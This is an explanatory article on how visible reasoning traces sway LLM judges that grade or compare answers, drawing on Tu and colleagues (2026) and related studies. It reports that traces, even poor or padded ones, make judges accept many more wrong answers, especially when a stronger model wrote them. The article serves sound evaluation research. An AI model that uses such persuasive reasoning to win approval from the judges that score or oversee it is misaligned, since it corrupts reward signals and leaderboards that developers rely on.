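# How visible reasoning sways AI judges that compare answers

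## What does a judge see when two AI answers are compared?

A judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. It reads a question with one or two answers, then gives a score or picks a winner. Developers rely on judges because people can't read the answers fast enough. Many of the models being judged now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the judge sometimes receives this reasoning trace along with the answer. The trace may help the judge spot a mistake, but it may also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer.

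*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example of visible reasoning misleading judges. The question was "Who is the girl in green day 21 guns?", which refers to the video for a song by the band Green Day. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered Amanda Kessel. The weaker judges in the study rejected that answer when they saw it alone but accepted it when they also saw the model's reasoning.

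The reasoning was poor. The model put the song on the wrong album, suggested the girl might have been a fan at the video shoot, and gave a name without any basis. It then wrote "Let me make sure" but repeated the same claim without checking anything. Still, the text reads smoothly, and each sentence fits the one before it.

### Judges and their verdicts

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole arrangement as a short formula:

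E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to evaluate, C is the context around it (usually a prompt template with instructions), ⊕ combines the two, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. The model receives x and C together, and the formula does not separate the answer from the rest of the input. If x includes a trace, the trace can therefore affect E just as the answer can.

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and either scores it, for example from 1 to 10, or decides whether it is correct. Tu and colleagues' judges did the latter. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that pairwise verdicts agree with human verdicts more closely than scores do. But a pairwise verdict is only relative, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

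Some of these verdicts go into benchmark results and leaderboards. NVIDIA's (2025) instructions for reproducing the scores of its Nemotron Nano 9B v2 model use OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge for one benchmark, HLE, because matching symbols wasn't enough to tell whether an answer was right. Other verdicts pick the best of several attempts at the same question, so the user sees only the winner. Developers also use verdicts in training, where the judge's score becomes the reward, the number that the model learns to increase. A bad verdict on a leaderboard gives a model the wrong rank, but a bad verdict in training does more damage because the model learns to produce more of whatever earned the score.

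### Three texts that go by the name of reasoning

The trace is what a model writes before its final answer, often between a pair of "think" tags. An explanation is part of the final answer and is addressed to the user. The judge may also write some reasoning of its own before it gives a verdict. These are easy to confuse, but a finding about one may not hold for the others. For example, an experiment that lets a judge reason for longer doesn't test the effect of showing it more of the answering model's trace.

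*Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, includes an example that shows a summarized trace alongside the final answer. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model works through three divisions in its thinking and arrives at 21, then explains the same method in its answer. A judge who saw only the answer would still see the working. In the Green Day case, the final answer was only a name, so hiding the trace left just the bare claim. Traces can probably change a verdict most when answers are that short.

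How far older results apply depends partly on whether the judge reasons before giving a verdict. To save computing, Tu and colleagues had their judges answer without reasoning first. Some of the newest models can't be used this way. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject any request to turn thinking off, according to Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort of "none". A judge that has to think first might catch the empty check in the Green Day trace, or it might still reach the same wrong verdict, and that example can't show which.

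### How a trace gets to the judge

A judge sometimes sees a model's reasoning even though nobody chose to show it. Google Cloud's *Thinking for open models* lists where each open model it hosts puts its reasoning. DeepSeek R1 and MiniMax M2 write theirs between think tags in the same field as the answer, so a program that copies this field into a judge's prompt also copies the reasoning.

Software can separate a model's reasoning from its answer, but it can fail in several ways. vLLM, a program for running open models on one's own machines, has a different parser for each family of models, and, as vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains, the operator has to pick the right one and switch it on. Most of the parsers in NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* need an opening tag, but DeepSeek-V3.1 writes only a closing one. If that model is paired with a parser that needs the opening tag, the entire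 reasoning trace can be treated as part of the answer. A model may also reach its length limit while it is still reasoning, which leaves no closing tag and no final answer to judge.

An evaluation script can also leave out the trace by accident. vLLM renamed the field that holds the trace from "reasoning_content" to "reasoning". A script that still reads the old field would send the judge only the answer, without warning, even if its author meant to include both.

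Researchers can also include the trace deliberately. Tu and colleagues asked their judges whether the answer was correct, and when they included the trace, they added a sentence explaining that the text between the tags was the model's reasoning and the text after them was its answer. A judge that receives a trace by accident gets no such explanation and may have only a stray tag to show where the reasoning ends.

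The trace can also be much longer than the answer. In a sample log from NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces*, a guide to stripping out traces before scoring, one response has 1,905 words of reasoning and 85 words of answer. A judge given both would read about 22 words of reasoning for every word it was meant to score.

### Which developers still return traces

DeepSeek and Mistral return the trace itself. In DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers the V4 models, the trace comes in a separate field next to the answer. In Mistral's *Reasoning*, it comes as a "thinking" chunk before the answer, and users of Mistral Large 4 can't switch that off. Anyone who runs an open model with vLLM can also read its trace.

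The largest American developers return at most summaries of their models' reasoning. No setting makes Claude return its raw reasoning. According to Anthropic, a user can request a summary written by a different model, and recent Claude models otherwise return an empty thinking field. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and sends a summary only on request. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, the default is to return only the final output, and summaries are optional. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* offers summaries and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which a user can send back in a later request but can't read.

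So an ordinary request to Claude, GPT or Gemini returns neither a trace nor a summary. Customers who reach Grok through Google Cloud get a count of the reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models process) but no reasoning text, according to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, however, asks outside firms that serve the company's open models to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it.

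This limits what outside researchers can test. They can study raw traces from open models, as Tu and colleagues did with answers from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. For the leading closed models, they have only summaries, which another model writes and which may leave out false starts. A developer that trains its own model can show a judge the full trace, regardless of what it offers customers.

### Four ways to show a pair

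A judge comparing answer A with answer B can see neither trace, both traces, only A's trace or only B's. The last two cases are one-sided showing, which can easily happen by accident, for instance when someone compares a DeepSeek model, which returns its trace with the answer, with a GPT model, which doesn't.

One-sided showing is a nuisance in a leaderboard and very useful in an experiment. Suppose that A wins half of its comparisons with B when the judge sees no traces. Now show only A's trace, and A wins 65 times out of 100. That might mean that the judge favors any answer with a trace, or that A's traces contain good evidence for A's answers. Next, show only B's trace. If A's wins fall to 35, whichever side has a trace gains 15 points from it, and the explanation that A's traces are specially good looks weak. If A still wins 65, the judge has something against B's traces in particular.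 (A careful experimenter also swaps the order of the two answers, because judges can favor a position on the page.)

Showing the judge both reasoning traces can hide their effect. If each trace sways the judge equally toward its own answer, the effects cancel and the win rate stays at 50%. But if model A tends to write ten times as much reasoning as model B, a judge that prefers long reasoning will favor A, even though the rule treats both sides alike.

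### When a trace is evidence

A trace may give a judge a good reason to change its verdict, so a rise in an answer's score after the judge has read the trace isn't enough to show bias. In one example from Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958, but the reference answer is 1957. In its trace, the model mentioned that some sources might give 1957 for the first imports, then settled on 1958 as the commonly accepted date. The stronger judges in the study (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1) recognized that the answer was wrong when they could see this trace. They gave only verdicts, so it's a guess that the mention of 1957 alerted them to the error, though a good marker would notice it.

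To tell whether the traces help or harm a judge, we have to count its mistakes on correct and wrong answers separately. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge calls correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it calls wrong. The pass rate is the share of all answers that it calls correct. In an invented example, two judges grade 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and perform identically until they see the traces.

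| | Either judge, trace hidden | Judge 1, trace shown | Judge 2, trace shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 60) | 48 | 57 | 51 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Right verdicts (of 100) | 76 | 87 | 75 |

The pass rate rises by the same seven points for both judges. Judge 1 has used the traces as evidence, since it now makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. Judge 2 has mostly become more generous. It rejects fewer correct answers, but it accepts a third more of the wrong ones, and it is worse at telling the two apart. With the traces hidden it accepted 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 points. With the traces shown, the gap is 45. For Judge 1 it grows to 70. (The gap is a rough measure, because a judge that merely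 grows more lenient can shift it a little.)

The count of right verdicts is less reliable, because it depends on how many of the answers were correct to begin with. If 94 of the 100 answers were correct and Judge 2 had the same error rates as before, its right verdicts would rise from about 79 to about 84 when it saw the traces. The count would rise because the judge accepts more answers and nearly all of them are correct, even though its judgment hasn't improved. About 94% of the answers were correct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that Tu and colleagues used, and they warn that the gain in agreement there can be an illusion.

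Their figures also need to be converted before they can be compared with the rates above. They define overconfidence as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, but their results give it as a share of all answers. One judge has an overconfidence of 38.2% with traces hidden, on a set where 76.8% of the answers are wrong. Dividing 38.2 by 76.8 gives a false acceptance rate of about 50%.

It seems too strict to bar a judge from using the trace when its job is to mark the final answer, since the trace can help show whether that answer is right. Tu and colleagues point out, however, that a judge that followed its instructions strictly would ignore the trace. Their more serious worry is that a judge may wrongly reject a correct answer because the reasoning behind it is bad. Models can reach correct answers by bad reasoning because developers typically train them on whether the final answer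 is correct and pay little attention to the steps.

They also doubt that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right could tell whether the reasoning is right, since a trace has many steps to check. This is too pessimistic for some tasks. Multiplying two numbers is much easier than finding the factors of their product, so a weak judge can check a trace that contains the multiplication. The Green Day trace has no comparably easy step. A judge could check almost nothing in it except the album, and only if it already knew which album the song is on.

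## Does seeing the reasoning make a judge accept more wrong answers?

Seeing the reasoning usually makes small judges accept more wrong answers, and it can do the same to large judges if a strong model wrote the reasoning. The most direct evidence is the main experiment of Tu and colleagues, in which ten judges marked the same answers twice, first without the reasoning and then with it.

Four models wrote the answers: Qwen3 in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. The questions came from four public datasets, 500 from each: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GSM8K (grade-school math) and MATH500 (competition math). Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, decided whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer, which the judges never saw.

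The three strong judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1) are large models that answer more of the questions correctly themselves than the weak judges do. The seven weak judges have 8 to 70 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM-4 families.

The prompt reads "If you are sure the answer is correct, say certain". Otherwise, the judge had to say "uncertain". The study counts "uncertain" as a rejection, but a judge might say it about an answer it rates as probably right, so a cautious judge can look worse than it is.

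### Ten judges on the same 500 answers

Qwen3-8B answered only 116 of 500 Natural Questions correctly (23.2%). As one of the judges, it accepted 57.8% of its own answers without the trace and 88.0% with it. GPT-4o's acceptance rate changed little, from 44.0% to 41.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 43.0% to 18.8%.

To see which answers account for these shifts, we have to convert the study's "overconfidence" figures as before, and do the same for "conservativeness", the share of all answers that were correct but rejected:

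false acceptance rate = overconfidence ÷ 76.8%

false rejection rate = conservativeness ÷ 23.2%

With the trace, the Qwen3-8B judge accepted 329 of the 384 wrong answers, or about 86%, up from 191 without it. Its overconfidence, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, was 65.8%. Claude's overconfidence fell from 22.0% to 5.8% with the traces, so its false acceptance rate fell from about 29% to 8%. But it also rejected 51 of the 116 correct answers, up from 11, which raised its false rejection rate from about 9% to 44%. Its conservativeness rose only from 2.2% to 10.2% because that measure is also a share of all answers, and only 23.2% of them were correct.

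The table gives the same conversion for all ten judges. The last column shows the accuracy each judge would have if half of the answers were correct, which is the average of its success rates on correct and wrong answers. Each cell gives the percentage with the trace hidden, then with the trace shown.

| Judge | Pass rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
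| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 88.0 | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 | 67 → 55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.0 → 84.0 | 50 → 81 | 16 → 6 | 67 → 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 → 83.6 | 75 → 80 | 5 → 6 | 60 → 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 → 93.2 | 77 → 92 | 10 → 3 | 56 → 52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4 → 79.0 | 58 → 74 | 6 → 6 | 68 → 60 |
| GLM-4-32B | 69.6 → 87.0 | 61 → 83 | 3 → 1 | 68 → 58 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2 → 63.6 | 19 → 57 | 25 → 15 | 78 → 64 |
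| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.2 | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 | 79 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 → 35.4 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 | 73 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 | 81 → 74 |

All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning traces. Tu and colleagues attribute this to "over-reliance on persuasive explanations" in the abstract of the version published in July 2026. The three strong judges accepted fewer wrong answers, though GPT-4o accepted just seven fewer out of 384. All three also rejected more correct answers, and of the three, only DeepSeek-V3.1 is more accurate with the traces on an equal mix of correct and wrong answers.

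Judging well without the trace did little to keep a judge from accepting more wrong answers once it saw the trace. GLM-4-Z1-32B agreed with the reference more often than any other judge when it saw only the answers (79.4% of the time), but its false acceptance rate tripled when it also saw the traces.

The results on HotpotQA are similar. The false acceptance rate of the Qwen3-8B judge went from 46% to 73%, while GPT-4o's fell from 21% to 16% and its false rejection rate rose from 21% to 38%. (Claude's figures for that dataset are unusable, because the paper prints another judge's pass rates in its row.)

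### How the share of correct answers hides the damage

By the study's own headline measure, Claude improved on Natural Questions. Its agreement with the reference rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, and yet the table has it falling from 81% to 74% on an even mix. Both figures are right, because agreement depends on the mix of answers:

agreement = share wrong × (1 − false acceptance rate) + share correct × (1 − false rejection rate)

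Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by more than three to one, so a judge could improve its agreement by becoming stricter, even if it also rejected more correct answers. With the trace, Claude's false acceptance rate fell by 21 points and its false rejection rate rose by 34. Given those changes, the trace improves agreement only when fewer than about 38% of the answers are correct, and lowers it when more are.

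For the Qwen3-8B judge, the trace would raise agreement on the opposite kind of dataset, one where most answers are correct. Seeing the trace lowered its agreement by 36 points on wrong answers and raised it by 11 on correct ones, so its overall agreement would rise if more than about 76% of the answers were correct. On GSM8K, where 94% were correct, agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. A judge that replied "certain" to everything would have scored 94.0%. The set had only 30 wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 12 of them without the trace and 26 with it.

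The MATH500 results show this without reweighting, because Tu and colleagues ran the judges on both the full set, where 84.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, and a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers. When the Qwen3-8B judge saw the reasoning, its agreement rose slightly on the full set, from 85.0% to 86.6%, but fell from 67.9% to 57.9% on the balanced set. Qwen3-14B's agreement fell only slightly on the full set, from 88.6% to 86.8%, but fell from 80.0% to 56.4% on the balanced set.

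Claude's error rates suggest that its agreement on the full set fell from 89.4% to 77.8%, though the paper prints the two figures the wrong way round. Claude became stricter, as it did on Natural Questions, but this time most of the answers were correct, so being stricter lowered its agreement.

The division between weak and strong judges also doesn't hold on the balanced set. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest judges, improved from 52.9% to 63.6% with the trace, mainly because it stopped rejecting correct answers. GPT-4o, by far the best judge, fell slightly from 95.7% to 90.0%. It accepted one wrong answer out of 70 without the trace and six with it, which is a small difference to draw conclusions from. DeepSeek-V3.1, the only judge that had come out ahead on Natural Questions, accepted more than 80% of the wrong answers with or without the trace.

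Whether a stricter judge is better also depends on how its verdicts are used. Suppose a developer samples many answers and keeps only those that Claude accepts. In the Natural Questions data, 23.2% of all answers were correct, compared with 49% of those Claude accepted without the trace and 69% of those it accepted with it. Losing some correct answers matters little if there are many attempts at each question. For the Qwen3-8B judge, the figures are 34% without the trace and 25% with it, so filtering with the trace barely improves on keeping every answer.

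*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) recommends assessing a judge by this kind of gain, since accuracy alone can mislead. But a judge that rejects 44% of correct answers would be hard to defend for a leaderboard, where every model gets one attempt at each question.

### Which verdicts changed

Tu and colleagues also tracked verdicts on individual answers. More than half of the verdicts stayed the same. On Natural Questions, most of the verdicts that the Qwen3-8B judge changed were on wrong answers that it had rejected and now accepted. These were 170 of the 500 answers (34.0%).

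Without the trace, the judge had rejected only 193 wrong answers, so the trace reversed 88% of its correct rejections. With the trace, it also accepted 83% of the wrong answers it had accepted before, so its verdict on a wrong answer without the trace barely predicted its verdict with it. If the trace had changed only the close calls, the answers the judge had rejected should still have been accepted less often than the others.

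Claude was misled in this way on only 0.6% of the answers, and on 16.6% it went from wrongly accepting to correctly rejecting. Its behavior on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is harder to interpret. It changed its verdict from "certain" to "uncertain" on 70 correct answers, which Tu and colleagues take as a sign that it is too critical. But its false rejections on GSM8K fell overall, from 161 to 139, so it must also have changed from "uncertain" to "certain" on about 92 correct answers. In total, it changed its verdict on about 160 of the 470 correct answers.

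Some of these changes are probably noise. The study ran its models at a temperature of 0.6, where a model can give different replies to the same prompt, so some verdicts would have changed even if the judge had seen the bare answer both times. Noise can't explain 170 changes in one direction against 32 in the other, but it may explain many of Claude's changed verdicts on GSM8K.

### Stronger models write more convincing mistakes

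The results so far are for answers by Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the four answering models. The strong judges resisted its reasoning traces but were swayed by DeepSeek-V3.1's.

Tu and colleagues had six judges grade DeepSeek's answers on two datasets, and showing the traces raised the pass rate in all twelve cases. On Natural Questions, DeepSeek got 46.4% right. GPT-4o accepted 52.8% of its answers without the trace and 91.6% with it. Converted as before, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%. DeepSeek's rate, when judging its own model's answers, rose from 18% to 94%. Claude was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 12% to 63%, and it also rejected more correct answers (22%, up from 8%). Its agreement with the reference fell from 90.0% without the trace to 55.8% with it, which is not much better than chance.

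Something in the traces made DeepSeek's wrong answers so convincing. Without the traces, GPT-4o accepted 17% of them, compared with 30% of Qwen3-8B's.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when they lead to a wrong answer, but they didn't test this. If the effect came only from the strength of the model that wrote the trace, it should grow fairly steadily as models get stronger. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate changed by −2, +7 and +6 points with traces from Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B, but rose by 70 points with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's accuracy was about 11 points higher than Qwen3-32B's 35.6%, which doesn't seem enough to explain such a large increase. Something particular to the way DeepSeek writes may be responsible.

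However, a much larger study supports the general pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to more than 4,000 problems in math, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges always saw the worked solution and reasoned before giving a verdict. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Similar gaps appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every judge.

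Zhou and colleagues compared the models only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once. This controls for the possibility that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot simply because those models fail only on hard problems. They found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is consistent throughout but wrong. This design can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer, because no judge saw an answer alone. Tu and colleagues' comparison does separate them, at least for DeepSeek.

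Zhou and colleagues also found that models that solve more problems are generally better judges. The relationship is nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, but it flattens out on hard math problems, where accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong solutions stays around 65% however capable the judge. When a strong model had written the solutions, GPT-4o was hardly more useful for filtering them than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. A better judge therefore seems to help least with answers from the best models, which are the ones developers most want to check.

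*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how weak judges come to accept a stronger model's mistakes. Some of its tasks were ARC puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong solution, it had adopted the stronger model's rule and rerun that model's worked examples without trying the rule on the new grid. The judge checked only what the stronger model had laid out, and a reasoning trace contains plenty of material for that kind of check.

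### Judging one's own answers

A judge might accept a trace because it resembles the judge's own reasoning. To test this, Tu and colleagues had the three Qwen3 models answer a question and then, in the same reply, mark the answer as certain or uncertain. They compared these verdicts with those each model gave as an outside judge.

Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers straight after giving them. As an outside judge, it accepted 61.7% when it could read the reasoning trace and 53.7% when it could not. Qwen3-14B shows the same pattern. Tu and colleagues conclude that the trace misleads a judge whether or not the judge knows it wrote the trace. The Qwen3-32B results give little support to that conclusion, because as an outside judge the model accepted about 84% of its answers with the trace and 85% without it, so the trace had no misleading effect to compare across the two roles.

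The comparison also leaves open whether models favor reasoning that resembles their own, since the outside judge was the same model and the text would have resembled its reasoning just as closely. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* did find that judges accept more wrong solutions when these resemble the ones they would have written. A judge may also make the same mistake unaided, in which case hiding the trace won't help. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers about medical images, the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the question solved again from scratch. The new answer repeated the original error in 79% of cases.

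The effect was much weaker in the self-judging runs, which used a different selection of Natural Questions, on which Qwen3-8B got 36.6% right. The false acceptance rate of the Qwen3-8B judge rose from 42% to 49%, compared with 50% to 86% in the main experiment. Qwen3-32B, judging the same answers, became stricter and more accurate when it saw the trace. On another selection, with 44.8% of answers correct, the pass rate of the Qwen3-8B judge rose by 28 points, close to the 30 in the main experiment. The effect is therefore large on two of the three selections, and the paper doesn't explain why the self-judging selection is so different.

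Claude's results are shaky too. Without traces, it accepted 43.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, but only 14.0% of Qwen3-14B's and 11.8% of Qwen3-32B's, although the larger models were right more often. This gap seems more likely to come from a difference between the runs than from a difference between the answers. Because Claude was already rejecting most of the larger models' answers, their traces lowered its pass rate by only three or four points. The drop from 43.0% to 18.8%, and the accompanying rise in false rejections from 9% to 44%, occurred only with Qwen3-8B.

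### Judges from 2026

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now old models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a repeat with newer ones. It tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about charts, medical scans and other images. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 180 answers, 96 of them wrong. Each judge saw the image and the answer, either with no reasoning or with 80 to 100 words of reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written while working out that answer.

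On average, the reasoning raised the false acceptance rate from 58% to 71% and lowered the false rejection rate from 23% to 12%. Overall accuracy only fell from 58.3% to a little under 57%, so looking at accuracy alone would miss nearly all of this change. After reading a plausible explanation of some kind, judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect". The figure was 10% when generic filler text replaced the explanation, so chance accounts for only a small part of these reversals.

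The size of the effect again depended on the judge. The eight open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, became about 20 points worse at rejecting wrong answers. GPT-5.4 became 8 points worse and Gemini 3 Flash 10 points worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became slightly better, although Luna accepted more wrong answers on a separate set of images.

Cai and colleagues separate two things that the error rates run together: how willing a judge is to accept an answer, and how well it tells correct answers from wrong ones. They measure the second as

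d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If a judge rejects correct and wrong answers equally often, d′ is zero. Across their 14 judges, the reasoning made acceptance more likely but left d′ about where it was. The judges had lowered the bar and learned next to nothing.

The same formula gives all ten judges in the Natural Questions table a lower d′ with the trace: it falls from 1.02 to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B, from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude, and from 1.49 to 1.40 for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek's drop could easily be chance, since there were only 116 correct answers. But DeepSeek's score on an even mix improved because it had been too lenient and the traces made it less so, without making it any better at telling the answers apart.

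Knowing the answer only partly protects a judge from being persuaded by a wrong one. Cai and colleagues also tested easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when they came without an explanation, but 77% when they came with one written to persuade. GPT-5.4 mini's rejection rate fell by 7 percentage points, even though it had answered 98.5% of the questions correctly.

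These results closely match Tu and colleagues' results for weak judges. They are weaker evidence about the effect of long traces, because a tidy paragraph written on request has none of the false starts and second thoughts of a real trace, and a judge may react to those quite differently.

Both studies limited how much their judges could think in these comparisons, which probably exaggerates the effect. Tu and colleagues had theirs reply immediately, and Cai and colleagues set theirs to the lowest reasoning level available. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave strong models an unfinished, incorrect trace by a weaker model. The strong models often still reached the right answer if they could go on reasoning, but tended to repeat the weaker model's mistake when they had to answer immediately.

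The wording of the prompt also matters, and Tu and colleagues used only one prompt for each condition. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), judges looked for missing steps in reasoning. They caught 31% of the gaps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the kinds of error to look for, with no more false alarms. A judge that has to say "certain" or "uncertain" gets no such list. The weak judges might have rejected some of the wrong answers they accepted if the prompt had told them what to check.

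## What in the reasoning moves the judge?

A trace could raise an answer's score for at least four reasons. It may contain real evidence, such as a calculation the judge can check. It may read well. It may show signs of deliberation, such as "wait" or "let me make sure", that suggest care. Or it may be long, and the judge may treat length as a sign of effort.

These explanations predict different results. If judges respond to evidence, a reasoning trace should help correct answers more than wrong ones, and sentences unrelated to the question should make no difference. If they respond to fluency, they should accept an answer less often when the same steps are written clumsily. If they respond to signs of deliberation, "let me check" should raise the score even when no check follows. If they respond to length, repetition alone should raise it.

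The results so far fit the first explanation poorly, since traces mostly made judges more willing to accept answers without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. These results can't distinguish among the other three explanations, because a natural trace is usually fluent, long and full of second thoughts all at once.

### Four irrelevant sentences

Tu and colleagues tried to separate the causes by altering the reasoning traces. They took Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 44.8% of them correct, and added four commonly known facts, 59 words in total, that were irrelevant to the question. These covered the length of the year, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in an adult, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. They also made versions in which some or all of the statements were false, such as one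 that the Earth takes 100 days to orbit the Sun. The statements were placed either before or after the model's reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of answers each judge accepted. "False" means the version that Tu and colleagues label entirely false.

| Judge | Trace hidden | Trace shown | True, at start | True, at end | False, at start | False, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
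| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

When the true sentences (59 words of general knowledge) came at the start, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, about what it was with no trace. The other two Qwen judges' pass rates fell to slightly below their rates for bare answers.

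GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, far below its 50.6% rate for answers without a trace. For this judge, the sentences cancelled the trace's appeal and also counted against the answer. Llama-3.1-8B's rate barely changed. Even in the version that lowered its rate most, where several of the sentences were false, it accepted 87.6% of the answers. That is well above its rate for answers without a trace, so almost any trace seems to be enough to sway it.

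Tu and colleagues report only pass rates for this experiment, so we can't calculate the false acceptance rates, but we can set limits on the errors. Of the 500 answers, 224 were correct. GPT-4o accepted 92 when the true sentences came first, so it rejected at least 132 correct answers, or 59% of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only five, so it rejected at least 219 correct answers and was no longer useful as a judge. Qwen3-8B accepted 150 fewer answers than before. The clutter improved its verdicts only if most of those answers were wrong.

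### Fluency or oddity

Tu and colleagues conclude that the natural fluency of a trace is a key factor in misleading judges. They may be right, but this experiment can't show it. Each added sentence is fluent, and the additions all sit at one end of the trace, so they don't interrupt the original reasoning. The additions mainly make the trace strange. A teacher who found four facts about geography and anatomy at the top of a history answer would wonder what had gone wrong, and might trust the rest less however well it read. Because the prompt requires certainty, such doubts carry a lot of weight.

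Work on bare answers, which have no chain of reasoning to interrupt, gives the oddity reading some support. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added an irrelevant sentence, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", to one of two competing answers. On one set of human preferences, five judges picked the better answer 75% of the time on average. That fell to 57% when the irrelevant sentence was in the better answer and rose to 84% when it was in the worse one. On factual multiple-choice questions, the averages moved by three points at most, but those judges had to pick one of ten options and couldn't choose "uncertain" as GPT-4o could.

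A direct test of fluency would change only the prose of the reasoning, for example by breaking up the grammar, and keep every step and claim. Tu and colleagues didn't run such a test. The nearest evidence is again about answers rather than reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a study of how judges rationalize their verdicts, cites work by Wu and Aji in which judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones.

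The comparison between true and false sentences is much cleaner, because changing "365 days" to "100 days" leaves the length, style and strangeness unchanged. Any further drop must come from the falsehoods. The Qwen judges' pass rates fell by another 3 to 14 points when the sentences were false. These judges accepted most of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, yet they seem to detect a plain factual error in the trace. The two strong judges show no such pattern. GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers with false sentences at the start than with true ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted more with false sentences at the end.

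More errors didn't reliably mean fewer acceptances, either. Tu and colleagues made the sentences false one at a time, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 18.4% to 13.4%, 8.6% and 7.8%, then rose to 23.4%. Mislabeling may partly explain this. In the prompts they print, the Pacific is still correctly described as the largest ocean in the "all wrong" version, but as the smallest in the version labeled as having three errors, which therefore has four. But ordering the results by the number of errors in the printed prompts gives 18.4%, 13.4%, 8.6%, 23.4% and 7.8%, which is no steadier. Tu and colleagues suggest that the type of error may matter as well as the number.

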